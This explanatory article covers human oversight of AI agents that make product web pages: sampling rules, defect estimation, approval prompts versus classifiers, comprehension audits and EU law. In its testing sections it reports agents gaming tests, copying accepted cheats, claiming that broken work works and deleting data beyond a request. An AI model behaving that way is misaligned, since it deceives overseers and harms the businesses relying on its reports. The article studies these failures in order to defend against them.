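A single defect is weak evidence that the agents' work has become worse overall. Manufacturers use the switching rules in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026) to decide how strictly to inspect, based on the results of several batches. The standard covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. Users first choose an acceptance quality limit, the highest average defect rate they will accept over such a series.

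IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for business software, sets out the rules of the 1999 edition:

| Current inspection | What happens | New inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Stop |
| Stopped | Quality has improved and the person responsible approves | Tightened |
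| Normal | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the person responsible approves | Reduced |
| Reduced | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular | Normal |

The switching score measures how long quality has been good. Under a plan that allows at most one defective piece, each batch that passes adds 2 and any failure resets the score to zero, so moving to reduced inspection requires 15 passes in a row. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, only a batch's first inspection counts towards tightening, so a batch that passes after repairs still counts as a failure.

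The 2026 edition adds a step in which randomly chosen batches from a producer with consistently good results can skip inspection. ISO's list of the main changes includes no new thresholds for the older steps, so the existing thresholds presumably still apply.

Suppose the company uses its acceptance plan of 50 pages as normal inspection. The standard has tables for choosing the other plans, but the ones here are invented. All three release a batch if at most one page in the sample is defective. With a reviewer who misses nothing, batches pass this often:

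| Defect rate | Reduced, 20 pages | Normal, 50 pages | Tightened, 80 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 81% |
| 2% | 94% | 74% | 52% |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | 9% |

Here is how the rules would work over several months:

| Week | Inspection | Defective pages in the sample | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Pass | Score 2 |
| 2 | Normal | 3 | Fail | Score 0; inspect the whole batch |
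| 3 | Normal | 0 | Pass | Score 2 |
| 4 | Normal | 2 | Fail | Second failure in three weeks, so tighten |
| 5 | Tightened | 2 | Fail | First of the five failures that would mean a stop |
| 6–10 | Tightened | 0 or 1 each week | Pass | Five in a row, so return to normal |
| 11–25 | Normal | 0 or 1 each week | Pass | Score 30, so the company may reduce |
| 26–30 | Reduced | 0 or 1 each week | Pass | Stay on reduced |
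| 31 | Normal | 0 | Pass | The agents have a new model, so the company returned to normal without waiting for a failure |

Even if the batch passes, the company repairs every defective page in the sample, and a covered "Order" button justifies searching earlier pages immediately.

The rules seldom trigger a needless response. At a 1% defect rate, the chance of two failures in a given five weeks is about 7%. The rules are also slow to allow reduced inspection, since agents with a 1% defect rate pass 15 batches in a row only about a quarter of the time. If the reviewer finds only 70% of defects, that chance rises to nearly half. A poor reviewer makes the agents look good, so the company should check the reviewer's results on seeded defects before it reduces inspection.

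The smaller samples are only for deciding on a release. The company still needs its weekly random sample of about 150 pages to monitor the model judge.

The standard is meant to put pressure on the producer by refusing batches. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an article from the American standards institute ANSI, calls this pressure "economic and psychological". An AI agent loses no money when a batch fails, so the pressure has to fall on the people who maintain its instructions and templates. The new edition's term "supplier" includes internal suppliers, according to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the maintainers should stop making pages, or pay for a review of every page, until they have removed the cause.

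### Estimating what both checks missed

The company can also use the defects it has found to estimate how many it has missed. Suppose machines find 30 defects, people find 20 in the same outputs without seeing the machines' results, and 12 are on both lists. If people are equally likely to find the defects that machines caught and the ones they missed, there are about 50 defects in total, including about 12 that neither found. At a 2% defect rate, a company checking 150 random pages a week would need about 17 weeks to cover pages containing 50 defects.

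| | Found by people | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by machines** | 12 | 18 |
| **Missed by machines** | 8 | Unknown |

Machines found 12 of the 20 defects that people found, or 60%. If machines also found 60% of all the defects, their 30 finds imply a total of 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general:

estimated total = (found by machines × found by people) ÷ found by both

Together the two checks found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different defects, so an estimated 12 remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method came into use for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

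For small numbers, a correction by the statistician Chapman adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. This gives 31 × 21 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 49. The usual 95% interval is roughly 38 to 61, so there could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 unseen defects.

Someone has to confirm every find first, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If 10 of the machines' 30 finds were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 20 × 20 ÷ 12, or about 33. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives the same inflation for a case where one list is complete and correct.

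The bigger problem is that the formula assumes that a defect found by people is no more and no less likely than any other to be found by machines. Here are two ways in which this can fail, each with 50 real defects of which machines and people find 25 each:

| | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Really unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines find 80% of one kind and 20% of another; people do the reverse | 8 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
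| Both find 80% of the easy defects and 20% of the hard ones | 17 | 37 | 4 | 17 |

The estimate is too high when the two checks find different kinds of defect, because few defects appear on both lists. If both checks find mainly the easy defects, many appear on both lists and the estimate is too low, which is more dangerous because the company will think it has found nearly everything. Defects that neither check can find don't affect the estimate.

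Estimating each kind of defect separately can help. In the first row, machines find 20 defects of one kind, people find 5, and 4 defects appear on both lists, which gives the correct total of 25 for that kind. The same calculation works in principle for easy and hard defects, but the two checks would share only one hard defect, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The company also can't tell from two lists which error it is making. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review that covers the same method in disease records, recommends at least three sources. Customer complaints could be the third.

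Studies of human inspectors mostly found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to the fact that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

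A person and a machine may differ more in which bugs they find than two people do. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in whole software projects, the best of ten models found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, although most of the other bugs the models reported were also real. The models tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of input. With so little overlap, the estimate could easily be too high.

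A rough estimate can still be good enough for a decision. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects and tested whether the estimate led to the right choice between passing a document and inspecting it again. Chapman's version did best, and better than always passing the document. If the company wants its checks together to find at least 70% of defects, finding 38 of an estimated 50 (76%) meets the target. The checks would miss the target if the real total were above 54, which the interval allows, so it would be sensible to have a second person read some of the pages.

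### What happens as tests accumulate

Adding a test for each defect people find doesn't guarantee that they will find fewer later. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports adding 52 automatic guardrails in two weeks, each in response to an incident. One blocked fixed colours in the code because they broke the app's dark mode. Each guardrail stopped the failure it was written for, and then a different failure appeared. A redesign of the app's festival pages passed all 543 tests but went live with a black rectangle at the top and cards that did nothing when tapped.

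Meiklejohn logged 22 incidents in the first week and 34 in the second. In each week, about half were cases where the agent had said that something worked and a user found that it didn't. These counts don't show that the guardrails were useless, because they don't account for how much work the agents did or which failures the guardrails prevented. New kinds of failure should also be expected, because once a test blocks a fault, the faults that still reach people are mostly ones that no test covers. The defect rate in the random sample is a better measure of whether the tests are helping.

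Agents can also pass a test without fixing the defect. An agent that sees "text wider than its box" can shorten the line, but it can also pass by shrinking the text until nobody can read it or by hiding the part that doesn't fit. Some agents will go further and produce work only to satisfy a test, and Vaid's experiments show how the treatment of one such cheat affects other agents.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code to suit the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw in the record a cheat that had passed the tests and been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

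Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but also learn a working method from the record. That would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

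If a spot check finds a cheat, the company should remove it from any templates, notes or shared files that agents read. This takes away the example, though Vaid did not test whether it stops the spread. The company should also restart the agents that saw the cheat. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

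Speed matters too. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted. A spot check after release comes too late to warn agents before the cheat is accepted.

These rates probably don't carry over to web pages. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could not pass the faulty test, whereas it can normally make a page whose text fits. The model also matters, since most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But a hastily written test can easily reject sound pages, and then an honest agent could not pass it either. The company should let agents report a test as wrong and have a person read those reports.

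Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The company could let agents run the overflow test while they work, and check for tiny or hidden text only after they finish. It should tell agents what customers need, including uncrowded pages, but it shouldn't turn the reviewer's verdicts into a score that agents can work towards. If the overflow test stops failing while the reviewer still finds product names that customers can't read, the agents have adapted to the test. The company then needs to rewrite the test and search the earlier pages again.

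## How much oversight the human operator should keep

The company's reviewer has so far inspected only finished pages. Its agents also take actions while making a page, such as editing a shared template or running a command on a database. A person could approve each action in advance, but nobody has time to approve everything. Whether a piece of work needs human review depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how reliably automated checks would catch it, and how much evidence the company has about this agent on this task.

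Here are possible answers for a page no customer has seen yet, a price on a live page, and a change to the production database, which holds the live product and order data the whole shop depends on.

| | Draft page | Published price | Change to the production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | A few minutes to remake the page | Money lost on every order until someone notices | Could stop all sales or destroy order records |
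| Can anyone undo it? | Yes | The price, yes; orders already placed, only with refunds and apologies | Partly, from a backup that lacks the latest orders |
| Can machines detect it? | Wrong links, yes; poor design, often not | Yes, unless the price database itself is wrong | Many dangerous commands, but not all |
| Evidence on this agent and task | Thousands of pages, sampled every week | Thousands of prices, all compared by machine | A handful of changes |
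| What a person should do | Inspect a sample before the pages go live | Approve unusual changes to the price database | Read and approve every change, after a trial on a copy |

A wrong price does more harm than a bad draft, but checking prices takes less of a person's time because a program can compare all of them with the price database every hour. The comparison can't catch a price that is wrong in the database, so a person could be asked to approve any change of more than 30% to a price there.

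Database changes need a human reader even if bad ones are very rare. Suppose a bad change would cost $100,000, a careful reading takes 15 minutes ($15), and the reader notices 70% of bad changes. By Deming's rule, reading every change pays for itself if more than about one in 4,700 is bad. If an automated check first blocks 90% of the bad changes, reading the rest pays for itself if more than about one in 470 of the changes the agents write is bad. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,400 changes in a row without a bad one to show that its agents do better than that, which would take more than five years at five changes a week.

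### What people do with approval prompts

People usually don't read an agent's permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Claude Code used to show an approval prompt before it ran most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is dangerous) decides instead.

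A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially made test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

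The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers had noticed those as often as they noticed the ones it caught, they would have stopped about 17 of them.

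Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But the drop also fits the laboratory finding that people miss rare targets, and dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in real work than one per session.

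In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It is hard to conclude much from that rate alone, because most of the commands are probably harmless. It matters more that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. For the people running those sessions, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all.

People behave very differently when the agent shows them a plan, a description of what it intends to do, before it starts. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them and have opinions about them. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch, since someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Users judge a plan against what they want, which they know well, and they see plans far less often than commands.

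The company could ask its agents for a plan before any job that affects more than one page. A person can judge a plan such as "widen the product box in one template and leave the prices alone" in a few minutes, but can't tell from the plan whether the agent will follow it. After the job, a script should list the files the agent actually changed, so that a person can quickly spot any that weren't in the plan.

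The 13.6% figure has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and couldn't know which files mattered, although people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment also tested actions, not finished outputs. A reviewer assigned to spend three minutes checking a page would probably do much better than a programmer interrupted by a prompt.

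The 89% figure also has limits, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, someone at the company might ask an agent to "tidy up the old products", and the agent might also delete those products' order histories.

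### Handing routine approval to machines

Anthropic concludes from its tests that a classifier should handle routine approvals, and the evidence supports this for reversible actions. Suppose the company's agents request permission 50 times per page, or 100,000 times a week, and ten of these requests are dangerous. At five seconds each, a person would need 139 hours to answer them all, longer than it would take to inspect every page. At the testers' rate, the person would approve eight or nine of the dangerous requests, while the classifier would approve about one. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as the earlier version did, it would raise about 400 false alarms, and in most cases the agent would only have to try again.

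Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

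One dangerous action a week is still too many if it can delete the order records, so the company should also limit what the agents can do. An agent that makes web pages doesn't need permission to delete orders, and without that permission neither a person nor a classifier has to catch the attempt.

Handing over approvals also frees people to look at results. According to Anthropic, agents in auto mode build and check web pages for an Adobe team that keeps prices and promotions correct across more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. A similar arrangement suits the invented company.

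Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep some actions under their own control. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages to other people, which they cannot unsend. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

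Given the 13.6% success rate, that advice makes sense only if the reviewer knows the database and makes a few careful decisions a week instead of clicking through prompts. Anthropic did not measure how many dangerous commands such a reviewer catches, so the 70% in the database example is a guess.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame how companies design the tools and the job. Besides doing their own work, people who use an agent must judge whether each step is safe and keep track of a long plan, all from text that appears faster than they can read it. They cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests or that the agent will do what its plan describes.

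The more the agent does, the less practice the person gets, and the less prepared they are when something unusual goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that careless approvals could also make agents worse. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that get even less scrutiny.

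This position paper draws on other people's studies, which support some of its claims better than others. There is good evidence, including the approval-prompt experiment, that attention fades within a session. There is much less evidence that months of supervising agents erode a person's skill. Some of it is self-reported, and one study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from checking web pages. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis that the paper does not test.

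Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This reply is good for approval prompts but weaker for finished pages, which a reviewer can evaluate at leisure, much like search results.

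Their remedies include several that the company already uses, such as having the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the AI's and planting known errors. They also recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and practice without AI, which the reviewer could get by building one page a month by hand. The company should also keep the decision to release pages away from anyone whose bonus depends on how many go out, because Mitchell and colleagues want the overseer to have no stake in approval. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and a better design doesn't always help. The improved display of agents' steps made people no more accurate.

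Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people should be interrupted less, that automatic checks should handle whatever needs no judgement, and that there should be clear limits on what an agent may do unasked. They disagree with Anthropic about supervision while the agent works, arguing that reviewing outputs alone misses too much, so people need to follow the agent's actions as they happen. They are right about database changes, because a review afterwards comes too late. But the covered button on a draft page will still be there when the reviewer opens the page, and following 100,000 actions to find it sooner would exhaust anyone.

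### Asking people to show that they understand the work

Whatever the company hands over, someone has to be able to step in when the machines fail. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without understanding is meaningless and propose a way to test for understanding. They have the leading AI labs in mind, where agents now write most of the code. An audit would go as follows:

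1. Independent auditors with technical expertise choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains a model. They choose some at random and others because nobody seems to have reviewed them closely. They study the work before telling the people responsible.
2. The auditors call those people to a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody can cram.
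3. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to answer on each important point. Nobody has to explain what happens inside a model beyond what the field understands.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the lab stops developing the work and holds back any release that depends on it until the people responsible have made up the gap. Repeated failures can cost a team its right to release anything and force the lab to withdraw earlier releases.

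Teams can appeal, and a failure must not count against anyone's performance review. Without that protection, people would have more reason to rehearse answers.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits are needed with the same formula as for detecting defective pages. If a quarter of pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but will often miss a limited one. Even if all 17 audits pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

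They also looked for signs that people already review less. They compared code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024, when they could detect no AI use, with changes from late 2025 to mid-2026. Throughout, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes, often with automated tools, the share with any human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

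Reviewers may not be working less, even though they write fewer comments per line. Over the same period, a typical regular contributor's code output grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.8 by 46% gives 1.3, so reviewers may have written slightly more comments in total, spread over far more code. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average. AI-written code may also need fewer comments on trivial slips. Still, if attention per line has fallen by roughly half, a completed review may no longer show that somebody understood the change.

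No lab has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading needs practical experience. Their premise that AI use can weaken understanding has some support from randomised experiments they cite, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. But people who understand their work can still miss faults in it. The maintainer of a template, for example, could explain it perfectly and never notice that it covers the "Order" button on a phone.

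The company doesn't need the full procedure for its draft pages. Once a month, someone from another team could pick a template at random and ask its maintainer which pages use it, where its prices come from and what would break without it. If the maintainer can't answer, nobody should change the template until the maintainer can. For database changes, the company can make the test part of the approval. Before a trial run on a copy, the approver writes down which records the command should change and roughly how many. If they expected 12 and the trial changes 40,000, either the command is wrong or the approver doesn't understand it, and either way it should not run on the real database.

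### What European law requires

Some operators have a legal duty to keep people in control. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate:

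- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

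High-risk systems fall into two groups. According to the National Law Review, one includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply to either group yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the first group and to 2 August 2028 for the second. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

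An agent that makes product pages would almost certainly fall outside these rules, but one that ranks job applicants could fall within them. Article 14 sets no sample size and does not require a person to approve every action. It also places most of the design duties on the system's provider. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and the organisations that use their systems. An operator still has to arrange the work so that its overseers can use the abilities on the list, since a stop button is of little use to someone with 100,000 prompts to answer.

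### One operator's week

Suppose one person at the company is responsible for all of this and spots 70% of the defective pages they inspect. If 2% of pages are defective, they need to inspect 213 random pages to have a 95% chance of spotting at least one, compared with the 150 pages in the earlier schedule.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect random pages | 213 at 3 minutes | 10.7 |
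| Inspect the pages that the judge rates most suspicious | 30 at 3 minutes | 1.5 |
| Inspect pages with seeded defects | 20 at 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Review plans | 10 at 10 minutes | 1.7 |
| Approve database changes | 5 at 15 minutes | 1.3 |
| Answer agents' questions | 40 at 3 minutes | 2.0 |
| Trace defects and write new tests | As needed | 6.0 |
| **Total** | | **About 24** |

Checking the random sample takes less than 11 hours, compared with 100 hours for checking every page. The whole job fits into three days only because the operator doesn't read what the agents write about their work. If each page came with a 500-word log, reading the resulting million words at 250 words a minute would take another 67 hours.

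*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees have turned to what the report calls "meta-work", monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. These figures don't measure working hours, and Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies do.

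The report also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, and it calls human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It hardly matters to the company, since a batch of pages can wait from Friday to Monday with little harm. An operator who treats every idle agent as waste will soon approve work without reading it.

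### Reducing inspection in stages

The company has no evidence about a new agent's work, so it should inspect every page at first. It can reduce inspection as evidence accumulates. These stages set how much of a person's week goes to checking random pages, while the switching rules for batches set how strict each release decision is. The thresholds are suggestions.

| Stage | What a person inspects each week | Hours | When to move on |
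|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial | Every page, with output limited to 300 | 15 | At most 3 defective pages, none of them critical |
| 2. Early production | 427 random pages out of 2,000 | 21 | Four weeks with defects on at most 1% of inspected pages, none critical |
| 3. Normal | 213 random pages | 11 | Ten more weeks like that, with steady results on seeded defects |
| 4. Established | 150 random pages | 7.5 | Stay here |

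The limit of 3 in 300 is based on the 3% defect rate at which full inspection breaks even. An agent with findable defects on 3% of its pages would have about a 2% chance of passing the trial. An agent with findable defects on 1% of its pages would pass about two times in three. If an agent fails, the company should correct the cause and inspect 300 new pages.

In the last stage, the reviewer has an 88% chance of noticing a 2% defect rate in any one week and more than a 98% chance over two weeks. The company should not reduce inspection further, because it also needs those 150 pages to monitor the model judge.

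Each kind of work has its own stage of oversight, because a year of good product pages doesn't show how an agent handles a database. At five changes a week, the database work will stay in the first stage for years, but overseeing it takes the operator little more than an hour a week.

Some events should send the company back:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical defect, whether the reviewer or a customer finds it | Go back one stage and search earlier pages |
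| A new model, or new instructions or tools for the agents | Go back to stage 2 |
| A new kind of page | Start that kind at stage 1 |
| Customers report a kind of defect that the reviewer has never recorded | Add it to the seeded defects to learn whether the reviewer can see it |
| The reviewer finds 9 or fewer of 20 seeded defects | Have someone else recheck that week's pages |
| Reviews get much shorter, but the reviewer passes as many pages as before | Check the seeded results, then offer a break or a change of task |

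A reviewer who catches 70% of defects on average would find 9 or fewer of 20 seeded defects in only about 2% of weeks, so such a result deserves attention. Going back a stage would be the wrong response, because it would double the number of pages to review, and a tired reviewer would probably miss even more.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter reviews, and for whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Disagreement may also fall because the agent has improved. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behavior to score well on it. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a page open without reading it. Finding a seeded defect is harder to fake, so the company should rely mainly on the results of those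 tests.
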